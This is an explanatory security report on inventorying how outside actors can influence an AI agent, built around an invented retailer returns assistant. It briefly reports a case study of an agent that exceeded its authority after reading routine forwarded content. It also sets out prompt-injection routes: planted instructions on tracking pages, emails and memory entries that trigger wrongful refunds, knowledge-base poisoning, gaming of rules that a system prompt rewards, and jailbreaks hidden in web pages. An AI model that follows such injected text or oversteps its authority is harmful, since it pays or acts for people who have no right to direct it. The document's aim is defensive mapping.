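# Mapping how outside actors can influence an AI component in a deployed system

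## What does a map of outside influence show, and why does an AI component need one?

Many products now contain an AI component, which is a trained model together with the code that feeds it and acts on its output. What the component does depends on what it receives from the person using the product and from documents, web pages, cameras, stored notes, suppliers and staff. Its influence surface is the set of places where an outside actor can supply or alter something that changes what it does. A map of that surface lists the places, records who can write to each one, and traces what the component could do as a result, such as paying out money or sending a message.

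Security engineers have drawn similar maps of ordinary software since the early 2000s, and much of their method still applies. But the contents of the map have to change for a component built on a language model, because text that the component reads for information can also work as an instruction to it.

### The returns assistant

A retailer's returns assistant can serve as an invented example. It chats with customers, reads the email they send, looks up the retailer's policy articles, opens carriers' tracking pages and receives photographs of returned goods from a camera in a store kiosk. It keeps notes on each customer and can issue refunds and send mail. A language model that accepts text and images makes the choices, and ordinary code does everything else.

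Suppose a customer has handed in a kettle at the kiosk and a carrier has taken it to the warehouse. She opens the chat and asks where her refund is.

1. The code assembles the context, which is everything placed before the model for one call. It starts with the system prompt (the retailer's standing instructions) and a description of each tool the model may use. It adds the notes from the customer's earlier sessions, her latest email and her question.
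2. The code searches the store of policy articles for passages that match the question and adds the best ones. This step is called retrieval.
3. The model generates text that continues from all of this. The text can be a reply to the customer or a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Here the model produces a call to open the tracking page. The model has no browser, so the code reads the line and fetches the page.
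4. The code appends the text of the page, now a tool output, to the context and calls the model again. The model asks for the kiosk photograph, and the code adds that too.
5. On the next call the model requests a refund to the customer's card. The code passes the request to the payment service, and the service's confirmation joins the context.
6. The model writes a reply and a confirmation email. It also writes a memory entry, a stored note that the code will put back into the context when she next returns.

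The model computes its choice of tool from the whole context, so any part of the context may affect that choice. No line of code states that a delivered parcel and an intact kettle lead to a refund. By the time of the refund, the context contains text from the retailer's prompt writer, a policy editor, the customer and the carrier, as well as a photograph of an object that the customer placed in front of the camera.

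An outside actor is anyone outside the AI component, including the retailer's own employee who edits the policy articles and the firm that supplied the model. Their influence is not necessarily hostile. For example, the retailer wants the carrier's page to affect the refund because the page reports whether the parcel arrived. The map has to record that page whether or not the carrier is honest, because a dishonest carrier would write to the same place.

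### The attack surface

The older idea behind such maps is the attack surface. Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, addressed a question raised inside Microsoft about how much more secure the version of Windows under development was than the version on sale. Because nobody could count the flaws that attackers had yet to find, Howard counted the features open to attack. Using past vulnerabilities, his group listed 17 kinds of attack point, including open network sockets, services that run by default, an enabled guest account and weak file permissions. Each had a weight between 0.1 and 1.0, and the weighted total gave a score for the whole system.

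Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9, about half. Adding Microsoft's web server to Windows Server 2003 raised the score by only 14.9 points, whereas adding the option pack to the older Windows NT 4, which included Microsoft's web server at the time, had raised the score by 281. Howard warned that the scores are useful only for comparing similar products, and that they measure only exposure. He compared this to banks, which are all open to attack, but that doesn't mean they all have a flaw that lets robbers in.

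His method depended on an expert who knew Windows and its history of attacks, which made it hard to repeat on other software. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System’s Attack Surface*, replaced the expert's list with a definition. They describe a system together with its environment, which consists of a user (who plays the attacker), a shared data store and other systems. The attack surface is then a triple, (M, C, I):

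- M is the set of entry points and exit points, the methods in the system's code that receive data from the environment or send data to it, whether directly or by way of another method.
- C is the set of channels, such as network sockets, through which the user or another system connects.
- I is the set of untrusted data items: files, cookies, database records and other lasting data that the user can also reach, and that the system reads or writes.

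For the returns assistant, M includes the functions that accept a chat message, load a policy article, fetch a tracking page and order a refund. C includes the chat connection, the mail connection and the link to the kiosk. I includes the customers' emails, the stored notes and, if an attacker can reach them, the policy articles. The surface depends on the assistant's environment, so connecting the assistant to a second carrier changes its surface even if the model stays the same.

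The definition supports a theorem. One system has a larger surface than another if its M, C and I each contain everything in the other's, and at least one of them contains something more. Manadhata and colleagues show that, against the same attacker and with everything else equal, the system with the larger surface admits more potential attacks:

attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B)

A potential attack is any sequence of actions in which the system takes in or sends out data. An attacker can run any sequence against A that he can run against the smaller system B, because A has all of B's methods, channels and data items. A also has at least one method that B lacks, and some sequence uses it, so that sequence is possible only against A. For example, if the retailer gives its assistant the tracking-page tool, every earlier route remains and the tool adds routes that begin on a carrier's page.

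The theorem is weaker than it may appear. Its definition of "potential attack" is broad enough to include an honest refund request. It cannot rank two systems that each have something the other lacks. It also requires everything else to be equal, which is hard to arrange with a language model because the description of a new tool goes into the context and may change how the model responds to inputs it could already receive. A large surface indicates that an attacker can probably exploit the existing vulnerabilities with less effort and do more damage, but the paper is explicit that it does not imply there are many of them.

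### Instructions and data in one sequence

A conventional attack usually relies on a flaw in the code. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing define a vulnerability by the difference between what a system does and what its designers intended. Their example is a program that should accept inputs of up to 512 characters and reject longer ones. If the programmer forgets to check the length, an attacker can send a longer string with commands in the excess, and the program runs them. Once the programmer adds the check, the program rejects the string.

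Now suppose that the carrier's tracking page includes a sentence stating that the retailer has approved a larger refund and that the assistant should pay it. The sentence is ordinary English, and the code fetches the right page and appends it intact. If the model follows the sentence, it produces a valid tool call, and the payment service accepts the call because the credentials are in order. A reviewer who reads the code carefully may find nothing to correct. Such text is called prompt injection when a model follows it as an instruction although its author had no authority to give one. US government researchers use the term agent hijacking when the injected text drives a system that can act. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* describes agent hijacking as an attack in which the agent takes in data containing malicious instructions.

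This happens because a language model receives the system prompt, the customer's question and the tracking page as one sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the operator's instructions priority over text in a document, an approach known as instruction hierarchy. This training makes the model less likely to obey the wrong author, but it cannot guarantee that, because the same learned calculation that reads the page also determines how much authority the page gets.

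Under Howard and colleagues' definition, the wrongful refund is still a vulnerability because the retailer did not intend it. An attack on a model can therefore still depend on a flaw. But the intended behaviour is harder to write down for the assistant than for the overlong string, where a maximum length is enough. The assistant's rule would be something like "believe the carrier about where the parcel is, and about nothing else". That rule depends on meaning, so no check on length or characters can enforce it.

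People have been able to steer software with valid input for as long as software has had settings. Manadhata and colleagues list the methods with which a web server reads its configuration files among the server's entry points. They are right to do so, because anyone who can edit such a file can switch off the password check with one well-formed line. However, a configuration file has a fixed grammar and a known location, and an administrator can restrict who writes to it. A web server also does not take settings from the pages it serves. The assistant's system prompt resembles a configuration file, but a sentence the assistant reads in an email or on a tracking page can have a similar effect.

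SQL injection is a closer comparison. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting a visitor's text into its own, and a visitor who types the right punctuation can make the database read part of that text as a command. Here too, instructions and data share one string. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text purely as a value. Language models have no equivalent so far. The operator's instructions and the carrier's page have to be in the same context because the model's job is to interpret one in light of the other.

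Worms and viruses are an even older precedent. Howard and colleagues describe how an attacker sends a program "treated as a piece of data" inside a carrier such as an email message, and an interpreter on the target machine then runs it. They advise counting the interpreters and the types of data each can run. A language model is an interpreter in this sense, but it can run any text in any language, so there is no file type to filter for.

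Systems have mixed instructions and data for decades. The new problem is the lack of a reliable way to keep them apart, which undermines some assumptions of the older maps. In a later article, *Attack Surface*, Howard advised developers to worry most about the entry points open to anonymous users, since anyone who can use the administrators' entry point already has an administrator's powers. The returns assistant may offer refunds only to customers who have logged in, but whoever wrote the tracking page never logs in, and that page's text enters the same context as the customers' messages. Howard had also noted in 2003 that a developer could falsify the count by routing many functions through a single counted point. A language-model component is designed to work this way. A list of its methods might show one function that calls the model, with refunds, mail, search and memory all behind it.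 The map is therefore useful only if it lists each piece of the context inside that call separately.

### What carries over from established security practice

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how well existing security practice suits AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus the software that gives it tools for "discretionary actions". The request concentrates on risks that come from the model: hostile data during training or use, deliberately planted backdoors, and models that cause harm even though nobody has tampered with them. It sets aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login mechanisms. It also mostly excludes chatbots and retrieval systems that do not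 act autonomously, but it covers the returns assistant because a refund changes something in the world.

NIST summarized the answers in report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents present novel threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting.

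*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), an independent review for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, covers more than 80 substantive filings. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a new one. Filers most often recommended isolation, supervision while the agent runs, and least privilege, the old rule that a program should hold only the rights its task requires. Practice seems to lag behind that rule. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against email and messaging abuse, reported deployments that give agents far too much access with too little containment, and asked for credentials that each cover a single capability. The returns assistant needs the right to issue refunds, so even strict least privilege can limit how much a misled model pays out but cannot stop it from paying the wrong person.

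Methods for establishing identity need more adaptation. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains standards for logging in, described users who give agents their own passwords and session cookies. The agent's actions then look the same as the user's in every audit log, so an investigator cannot tell which of them was responsible. The Computing Research Association's *CCC and CRA Response to Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) went further than most and called current security models inadequate for autonomous agents, partly because it is still unclear how a person should delegate credentials to one.

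Incident response fits worst. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both objected that federal definitions of a security incident do not suit cases where an authorised agent does the harm. A NIST workshop in May 2026 reached a similar view. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, conventional monitoring of networks and devices may miss a prompt injection, and disconnecting one machine may not contain an agent with access to many services.

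These filings are opinions, and often self-interested. Wallsten and Oh Lam observe that several filers who want verifiable identities for agents are promoting their own designs. The filings still largely agree about indirect prompt injection, which arrives through content that someone else planted. Respondents ranked it as the top threat and did not accept the model's own refusals as a sufficient control. Two policy organisations cited research in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past them more than 90 percent of the time. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others therefore asked for at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. In the returns assistant, that layer could be a few lines in the refund code that reject any payment above the price of the order, whatever the context contains.

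## When is a route of influence direct, and when is it indirect?

Security researchers use "direct" and "indirect" in two ways. In the older work on attack surfaces, the words describe where a piece of code sits in the system. In work on AI, they describe whether the attacker submits the input himself. The same document can count as direct in one sense and indirect in the other, so anyone drawing a map has to choose one.

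### Two meanings of "indirect"

Manadhata and colleagues call a method in a system's code a direct entry point if it receives data straight from the environment. This happens when a user or another system calls the method, or when the method reads a stored file or gets a result from another system it calls. A method is an indirect entry point if it receives that data from another method in the same system. In their example, a web server takes a visitor's login details through one method, which is a direct entry point, and passes them to a method in its authentication module, which is an indirect one.

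In the returns assistant, the function that loads a policy article and the function that fetches a tracking page are direct entry points. The function that assembles the context is an indirect entry point because it receives both texts from other functions. By this definition even a customer's chat message reaches the model indirectly, since ordinary code receives it first.

The AI meaning of "indirect" comes from *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023). They pointed out that once an application retrieves text from elsewhere, an attacker can plant instructions where the application is likely to find them, without ever using the application. They called this indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the language model.

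Suppose an attacker slips a false paragraph into the retailer's policy articles. The function that loads the article reads it from a data store, so Manadhata and colleagues would call the function a direct entry point. In AI security, the same route is indirect because the attacker never contacts the assistant. Manadhata and colleagues use the word this way once, when they note that a user can send data "indirectly" by writing a file that the system later reads. Their usual definition, based on where the code sits, helps an engineer decide where to put a check. But this report maps how people outside the system can influence it, so it uses "direct" and "indirect" in the AI security sense from here on.

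The distinction between direct and indirect routes mattered in practice from the start. In early 2023, Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but followed the jailbreak when it was in a web page. Microsoft had evidently guarded the chat box more closely than the web pages the model read. These were demonstrations, so they show that the indirect route worked but not how often.

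NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), adopts the distinction. It defines a direct prompting attack as one by the system's primary user, who needs only to be able to submit queries ("query access"). In an indirect prompt injection, a third party uses "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will take in while it runs, and the primary user is often the victim.

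OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term "prompt injection" only when a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model. A customer who types "ignore your refund rules" into the chat is therefore attempting a prompt injection by NIST's definition but not by OpenAI's. Two counts of prompt injections may not be comparable if they use different definitions.

### Four questions that settle a case

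NIST's definitions combine two tests: whether the attacker is the user, and whether the attack comes through the user's input or some other resource. The tests usually give the same result. When they don't, it helps to ask four separate questions about the input.

1. Who wrote it? The author is whoever chose the words or the facts, which may not be the person whose name is on the message.
2. Who delivered it? This can be the author, another person, or code that fetches a page or loads a note.
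3. Whose authority does the component act with when it reads the input? In the returns assistant, the retailer's credentials pay every refund, but the customer who has logged in determines whose orders and records are within reach.
4. When does it take effect? An input can work at once, or wait in a mailbox or a memory entry.

The first two answers usually determine whether a route is direct or indirect. It is direct if the attacker personally submits the input to the component's own interface, and indirect if he relies on the system or another person to deliver it. The answers about authority and timing show how much damage the input can do and when someone could still stop it.

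A map should treat authority as a separate question because the attacker often has none. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, someone gets a system to use its powers for his benefit. An outsider with no account at the retailer can therefore cause a refund if his text reaches a session that is authorized to issue one.

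The table applies the questions to four cases in which the label is open to dispute.

| Case | Who wrote it | Who delivered it | Whose authority | When it takes effect | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer pastes in an attacker's text | The attacker | The customer, unaware of its purpose | The customer's | At once | Indirect |
| A customer emails an instruction about her own return | The customer | The customer, through the retailer's mailbox | The customer's | When the assistant next reads her mail | Direct, with a delay |
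| One customer's note reaches another's session | The first customer | The code that loads notes | The second customer's | In a later session | Indirect |
| An employee forwards an outsider's message | The outsider | The employee | The employee's | When the assistant reads it | Indirect |

Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which a website adds a hidden prompt to text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT. They also expect attackers to persuade users to try prompts in languages the users can't read. Both routes are indirect because the user is not the attacker. NIST's glossary makes this classification less clear, because it contrasts indirect injection with "user-provided input", and pasted text is provided by the user. Fortune (2025) reported that after OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, researchers steered its agent with a few words hidden in a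 Google Doc or a clipboard link.

Whether the route is direct depends partly on the customer's intention. If she finds a jailbreak on a forum and pastes it in to get a refund she isn't owed, she is the attacker and the route is direct, even though a stranger wrote the words. Whatever her intention, the text arrives through the chat box from a logged-in customer, so the login identifies who delivered the text but not who wrote it.

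The retailer invites customers to email the assistant, so the mailbox is one of the assistant's own interfaces. A customer who emails an instruction about her own return is using a direct route, because she could have typed it into the chat with the same effect. If a member of staff asks the assistant to summarise the week's mail, the customer's instruction enters a session with the employee's authority, and the route becomes indirect. Greshake and colleagues described this indirect version, in which emails target the recipient's personal assistant. A delay before the assistant reads the email can also matter. An email that was harmless in March, when the assistant could only answer questions, may cause a payment in April if the retailer has since added the refund tool.

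**A note in the wrong session.** The retailer files notes by customer, so one customer's note should never reach another. It can still happen if two people share an account or if staff merge two records by mistake. The first customer typed his message directly, the model condensed it into a memory entry, and the code later loaded the entry for someone else. His influence on his own session was direct, and his influence on hers is indirect. A log may show the model as the entry's author, which hides the person whose words it came from. (Greshake and colleagues showed in a test application that a stored instruction could take hold again after a reset.)

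When an employee forwards an outsider's message to the assistant, the outsider's text arrives from a staff address. If the assistant gives more weight to mail from staff, the outsider benefits without breaking into anything. If the employee adds "please deal with this", she has given a real instruction, but the outsider controls its content.

Nobody in the chain needs to intend harm. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) is a case study of an agent that exceeded its authority after receiving routine forwarded content that was not an attack. The study identifies six features of that content known from research on persuasion, none of which is a command. For example, the content named prominent people or institutions, addressed the agent's role, stressed how easy a tool was to install, and presented the moment as the right time to act. The researchers chose these categories after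 the event and do not claim that the features caused the agent to exceed its authority. A single case can't show whether plainer content would have led to the same result.

### Influence without instructions

So far most of the examples have involved text that tells the model what to do. But the assistant exists to act on information, so anyone who supplies the information can affect the outcome without giving an order. This can happen in at least three ways:

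- **False facts.** A tracking page reports that a parcel arrived on Tuesday when the customer never sent it.
- **Chosen emphasis.** A customer's email describes at length the trouble a faulty kettle has caused her and leaves out that she dropped it. Every sentence is true.
- **Features that the model rewards.** The system prompt tells the model to treat an unbroken seal as proof that an item is unused, so a customer buys a roll of similar seals and puts one on the box before the kiosk takes its photograph.

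The four questions work equally well here because none of them depends on the input's content. A customer who lies in the chat uses a direct route, and a dishonest carrier uses an indirect one. The usual names fit less well. Vassilev and colleagues list poisoning a knowledge base, such as the retailer's store of articles, among the techniques of indirect prompt injection, but a poisoned article can contain only false statements, with no instruction for the model to follow.

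Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, measured how an attacker can exploit a feature that the system prompt rewards. The study tested an email agent that decides, without human review, whether to follow the link in a message or block it. Litvak assembled 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them legitimate and half phishing (messages that lure people to fraudulent pages). The phishing emails contained real malicious links from two public feeds. A language model wrote the text around these links to deceive human readers, and the text contained no instructions aimed at the agent. Eleven models judged every email under each of ten prompts, which gave 220,000 judgements.

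When the prompt cast the agent as an assistant to a busy executive, the models let through an average of 55 percent of the phishing. A prompt that put security first cut this to 7 percent, but the models then also blocked 57 percent of the legitimate mail.

In ordinary phishing, the sender's address and the link usually belong to different internet domains. Litvak therefore tried a more precise rule, instructing the models to base their decision primarily on whether the two domains matched. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had caught an average of 32.8 percent of phishing under six general prompts. With the domain rule, it caught 93.7 percent and wrongly blocked only 3.8 percent of legitimate emails.

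An attacker can satisfy this rule by registering a domain for about $10 a year and using it for both the address and the link. Of the 1,000 phishing emails, 73 used the same domain for both. The table gives the average share that the eleven models caught.

| Prompt | Other phishing caught | Phishing with matching domains caught |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions, no mention of domains | 54.9% | 81.2% |
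| Check whether the domains match | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| The same check, with a warning not to trust the email's content | 92.4% | 46.5% |
| Put security first | 93.1% | 96.6% |

The 73 emails also differ from the others in style: they have no urgent language or bad grammar. The fairest comparison is therefore between prompts on those same emails. The models caught 38 percentage points fewer of them with the domain rule than with minimal instructions. They could identify many of these emails as phishing but accepted them because of the rule. The prompts also worded the question differently, which could account for some of the gap. However, in a separate test on two Gemini models, Litvak found that the system prompt mattered much more than the question's wording.

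The models' answers support this explanation. Of the 457 answers that let a matching-domain email through, 281 were long enough to analyse, and Litvak reports that 98 percent of those cited the matching domains as evidence that the email was legitimate. That figure may be too high, because it comes from a keyword search and the most common single pattern in the published breakdown appears in only 65 percent. About a tenth of the long answers are more revealing, because they mention something suspicious and then dismiss it. One described the link's path as unusual but concluded that this "does not override domain consistency".

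Some models resisted, including Qwen 3, which caught 97.1 percent of the other phishing emails and 94.5 percent of the matching-domain emails under the same rule, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 98.7 to 30.1 percent. With only 73 matching-domain emails, each model's figure for them is uncertain by 10 to 12 points. The study used fast, inexpensive models and dates from March 2026, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer models.

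The domain rule also looked better in the main test than it would in a real mailbox. The sender and the link shared a domain in 98.4 percent of the test's legitimate emails, but colleagues often send links to shared documents and video meetings on other sites. When Litvak tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains, it blocked 72.

Litvak then tried to repair the prompt by allowing the models to block an email with matching domains if something else looked wrong. Ten of the eleven models caught more of the 73 emails, but the share of legitimate mail wrongly blocked under the new prompt varied widely, with GPT-4o-mini at 8.2 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 67.6 percent. In a final test, Litvak reran ten emails that had already got past three of the models, and between seven and nine got past each model again. That result adds little, since Litvak had picked the emails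 because they succeeded. The answers do show a limit, though, because the models had nothing else in the email to go on and judged unfamiliar domains by how respectable the names sounded.

An attacker can exploit a system prompt without being able to write to it, if he knows or can guess which features count in an input's favour. Guessing was easy in the phishing study, since matching domains are a common sign of legitimate email. Attackers can also get a model to reveal its prompt. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a few fixed queries extracted more than 60 percent of the prompts for some models and datasets. The map's entry for each input should therefore list those features and who can produce them. For the kiosk photograph, the list would include the seal.

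### Why a filter for instructions misses this

Many defences against prompt injection depend on recognising instructions. Vassilev and colleagues list several, including filtering instructions out of third-party text and prompting the model to ignore any it finds there. Some operators use a separate model to classify each input as malicious or normal before it reaches the agent.

A filter of this kind can catch a tracking page with an instruction for the assistant to pay a larger refund, but not one with a false delivery date. An accurate page would contain the same sentence with a different date, and nothing in the text shows whether the parcel arrived. The phishing emails with matching domains pose the same problem, since each looks like an ordinary request to review a contract or a proposal.

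Even attacks that contain instructions can come close to this. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. When a user asked for research into the day's emails about a new employee process, the attack worked in half of the tests. According to OpenAI, classifiers do not usually catch such fully developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

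A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would ignore every order on the carrier's page but still accept a false delivery date, because the retailer wants it to use the date given there. A better filter would not solve this either. To catch a false date, the retailer needs a second source that the carrier can't write to, such as the warehouse's own record of what came in. Litvak reaches a similar conclusion about phishing and suggests giving the agent outside facts, such as the age of a domain, but does not test whether that works.

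## How do you find and record every input?

Design documents for an AI product usually describe the user's question, the model and its tools, but skip the code that assembles the context. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* calls that code "a first-class security boundary". Trust assumptions build up there unnoticed as the code retrieves, rewrites, stores and reuses text. In the returns assistant, for example, the code copies a product name from the order database into the context. The programmer probably trusted the database because it belongs to the retailer, but a stranger may have typed the name.

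An inventory therefore has to start from the running system. The six steps below begin with what the model receives, trace that back to the people who can change it, and then add the inputs that the model never receives as text.

### Step 1: Fix the boundary and the actions that matter

An input is anything that crosses a boundary, so the list of inputs depends on where the boundary is. If the retailer draws it around the model alone, everything arrives through one function call and the list has one entry. If the retailer draws it around the whole company, the policy editors and the order database are inside and are left off the list. The useful boundary is around the AI component, which includes the model and its surrounding code but not the article store, the order database, the mailbox, the kiosk or the payment service.

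The next step is to list the actions the returns assistant can take. It can pay a refund, send an email, save a memory entry, reply in the chat and open a web page. Even opening a page can expose a customer's details, because the request goes to someone else's server and the address can contain them.

Microsoft also recommends deciding early which actions the system should never take. The retailer might rule out paying more than the price of the order, paying a card that wasn't used to buy the item, and mailing one customer's details to another. Its list of harms should also include refusing a refund that a customer is owed, since a false input can cause that as easily as it can cause a wrongful payment.

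### Step 2: Capture a real call and label its context

The retailer's engineers record the complete request to the model immediately before the code sends it. An earlier recording may differ from what the model receives, because the code may still shorten, translate or reformat the text. The engineers then mark where each segment of the request begins and ends, and which part of the code added it.

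Finding every input requires captures from several calls to the model. In the kettle conversation, the tracking page is missing from the first call, and the payment service's confirmation appears only in the last. Awkward cases, such as a failed refund, are also worth capturing because the model reads error messages too.

The engineers have to label each field separately, because one segment can contain text from several sources. In an order record, for example, the retailer's software generated the order number, the customer typed the delivery address, and the product name came from a third source. Comparing two customers' captures helps identify these sources. Text that differs between them usually comes from stored data, while text that is the same in both usually comes from a template or a setting. The engineers label both kinds of text, because someone wrote the template too.

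This is how they might notice that the system prompt begins with the customer's name. A developer wanted the assistant to greet customers by name, so the code inserts whatever name the customer has entered on her account page. She can therefore put a few words of her own into the retailer's instructions.

### Step 3: Trace each segment back to a person or an organisation

For each segment, the engineers ask what wrote it, then what wrote that, and continue until they reach a person or an organisation. "The order database" is not a final answer, because a database holds only what something else has put there. The product name leads back like this:

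context ← order record ← product catalogue ← nightly import ← listing form ← marketplace seller

A marketplace seller is an independent trader who sells through the retailer's website. Anyone who can open a seller's account can write a line of text that later reaches a session able to pay refunds. The trace should cover everyone who could write to the field, not just those who normally do. For example, the retailer's catalogue staff can edit product names, and so can anyone who gets control of the nightly import.

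Text that a model wrote is harder to trace. The model generates a memory entry from its whole context, so anyone whose text was in that context, including the carrier, could be an author of the entry.

People can also affect a segment they cannot write to. A customer cannot edit the policy articles, but her question determines which passages the code retrieves. If the code drops the oldest text when the context gets too long, a very long email can push out the notes from her earlier sessions. The inventory should name her in both rows and state what she can do.

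### Step 4: Add what never appears in the context

Some inputs change what the model does with a context without being part of it:

- The weights are the numbers that training produced. An adapter is a small extra set of weights that adjusts a model for a particular job.
- The tool list determines what the model can ask for. The descriptions of the tools are in the context, but the code that decides which tools to offer is not, and neither are the programs behind them.
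- Routing is the choice of which model answers a given message. A retailer might send short questions to a cheaper model.
- Sampling settings control how the model's probabilities become text. A higher "temperature", for example, makes it pick unlikely words more often.
- Filters block or alter text on its way into the model, or tool calls on their way out.

Engineers find these inputs in configuration files, release records and the model supplier's terms. Outsiders can affect some of them. If the length of a message determines which model receives it, a customer can choose the model by changing the length, and may choose the one that is easier to mislead.

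During retrieval, the code typically turns the question and the articles into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and looks for the nearest match. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of earlier research on agents, treats this matching as a separate attack surface because an attacker can write text whose embedding is close to those of many questions. The model that computes the embeddings therefore belongs in the inventory, even though the captured context contains only the passages it helped to choose.

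### Step 5: Add the conventional inputs

The assistant is also an ordinary web application. OWASP's *CRV2 ReducingAttSurf*, an archived draft from a volunteer organisation that publishes security guidance, lists things for code reviewers to check, such as file uploads, searches and configuration. NIST's 2026 request for information left out the weaknesses that agents share with other software, and an engineer who works only from AI guidance may leave them out too.

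Some inputs reach the model's context indirectly. The sender of an email chooses the attachment's file name, which the code may copy into the context to identify the file. The code may also turn a photograph's metadata, such as the date and the store number, into a caption. If a support tool asks a model to summarise error logs, anyone who can cause an error containing text they chose can get that text into the context.

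Other inputs never reach the model but change what happens around it. The browser sends a header with the customer's preferred language, and the code may use it to pick a translation of the system prompt. If the Portuguese translation still has the old refund rules, a customer can get them by changing a browser setting. A queue passes messages from the warehouse to the assistant, so any program that can post to the queue can report a parcel as received. Environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts, may hold the refund limit and the address of the payment service.

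OWASP also calls backups an often ignored part of the attack surface. It is concerned about theft, but a backup is also an input when staff restore it. If a policy editor deletes a planted paragraph and the store fails a week later, restoring last month's copy brings the paragraph back.

### Step 6: Record five facts about each input

Each input gets a row with the same five facts:

- Its writers are the people and organisations found in step 3. Which of them a given attacker could be is a separate matter, and depends on access.
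- Its transformations are the changes that code or a model makes between the writer and the point of use.
- Its timing is when it takes effect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that planted text may precede the harmful action by hours or days.
- Its persistence is how long it goes on having an effect if nobody intervenes. Their table of attacks records this too, with values such as "session", "index", "memory" and "update channel".
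- Its reachable actions are those from step 1 that it could change.

For the last of these, Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. An engineer should therefore enter every action that the code allows, even those the model has refused to take in tests. Anything that makes an input less risky can go in a note under the row.

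The table applies this to the returns assistant. "Any action" means any of the five in step 1, and "any later action" means any of those still to come when the input arrives. Most people would list the first eight rows after reading a description of the product. The other twelve come from the captures, the traces and the settings.

| Input | Who can write to it | Changes on the way | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | What it can reach |
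|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | The customer | Cut at a maximum length | At once | The session | Any action |
| Email text | The customer; anyone she quotes; anyone who can forge her address | HTML becomes plain text | When the code next loads her mail | As long as the mailbox keeps it | Any action |
| Policy article | Policy editors; anyone with access to the store | Split into passages; the customer's question selects some | When a question matches | Until an editor changes it and the index is rebuilt | Any action |
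| Tracking page | The carrier and its web suppliers | HTML becomes plain text | After the model opens it | The session | Any later action |
| Kiosk photograph | The customer, through the object; anyone who can alter the camera | Resizing and compression | After the model asks for it | As long as the photo archive keeps it | Any later action |
| Memory entry | Everyone whose text was in the earlier session; staff who edit notes | The model condenses a conversation | In the next session | Until someone deletes it | Any action |
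| System prompt | The retailer's prompt writers; anyone who can release a new version | Code fills in the blanks | Every call | Until the next release | Any action |
| Tool list and descriptions | Developers; suppliers of tools | Reformatted for the model | Every call | Until the next release | Any action |
| Customer's name | The customer, on her account page | Pasted into the system prompt | Every call in her sessions | Until she changes it | Any action |
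| Product name | The marketplace seller; catalogue staff | Nightly import, then copied into the order | When the code loads the order | As long as the order record | Any action |
| Delivery note on the tracking page | Whoever booked or redirected the parcel | The carrier's page mixes it with the carrier's own text | After the model opens the page | As long as the carrier keeps it | Any later action |
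| Email subject and attachment names | The sender | Copied into a line above the email | With the email | With the email | Any action |
| Image attached to an email | The sender; whoever made the image | Resizing | With the email | With the email | Any action |
| Photograph's date and store number | Kiosk software; staff who set its clock | Turned into a caption | With the photograph | With the photograph | Any later action |
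| Warehouse queue message | Warehouse staff; any program that can post to the queue | A status code becomes a sentence | After a scan | As long as the order record | Any action |
| Payment service's replies and errors | The payment service | None | After a refund request | The session | A second refund, an email, a memory entry |
| Browser's language header | The customer | Selects a translation of the system prompt | At the start of a session | The session | Which instructions the model gets |
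| Weights and adapter | The model's supplier; the retailer's own trainers; authors of training data | Training; compression to save memory | Every call | Until someone replaces them | Any action |
| Routing, sampling settings and filters | Developers; suppliers of filters; the customer, if her message determines the route | None | Every call | Until the next change | Which model answers, how variable its answers are, what gets through |
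| Environment variables | Administrators; release scripts | Text becomes limits, addresses and credentials | When the service starts | Until a restart with new values | How much the refund code can pay, and through which service |

The delivery note is easy to miss because it has a different author from the page around it. Carriers often let people add a line such as "leave with neighbour" when they book or redirect a parcel, and the tracking page may display the note. A customer can therefore add text to a page that the retailer thinks of as the carrier's. If the assistant gives more weight to the carrier than to customers, the customer's note gets some of that extra weight.

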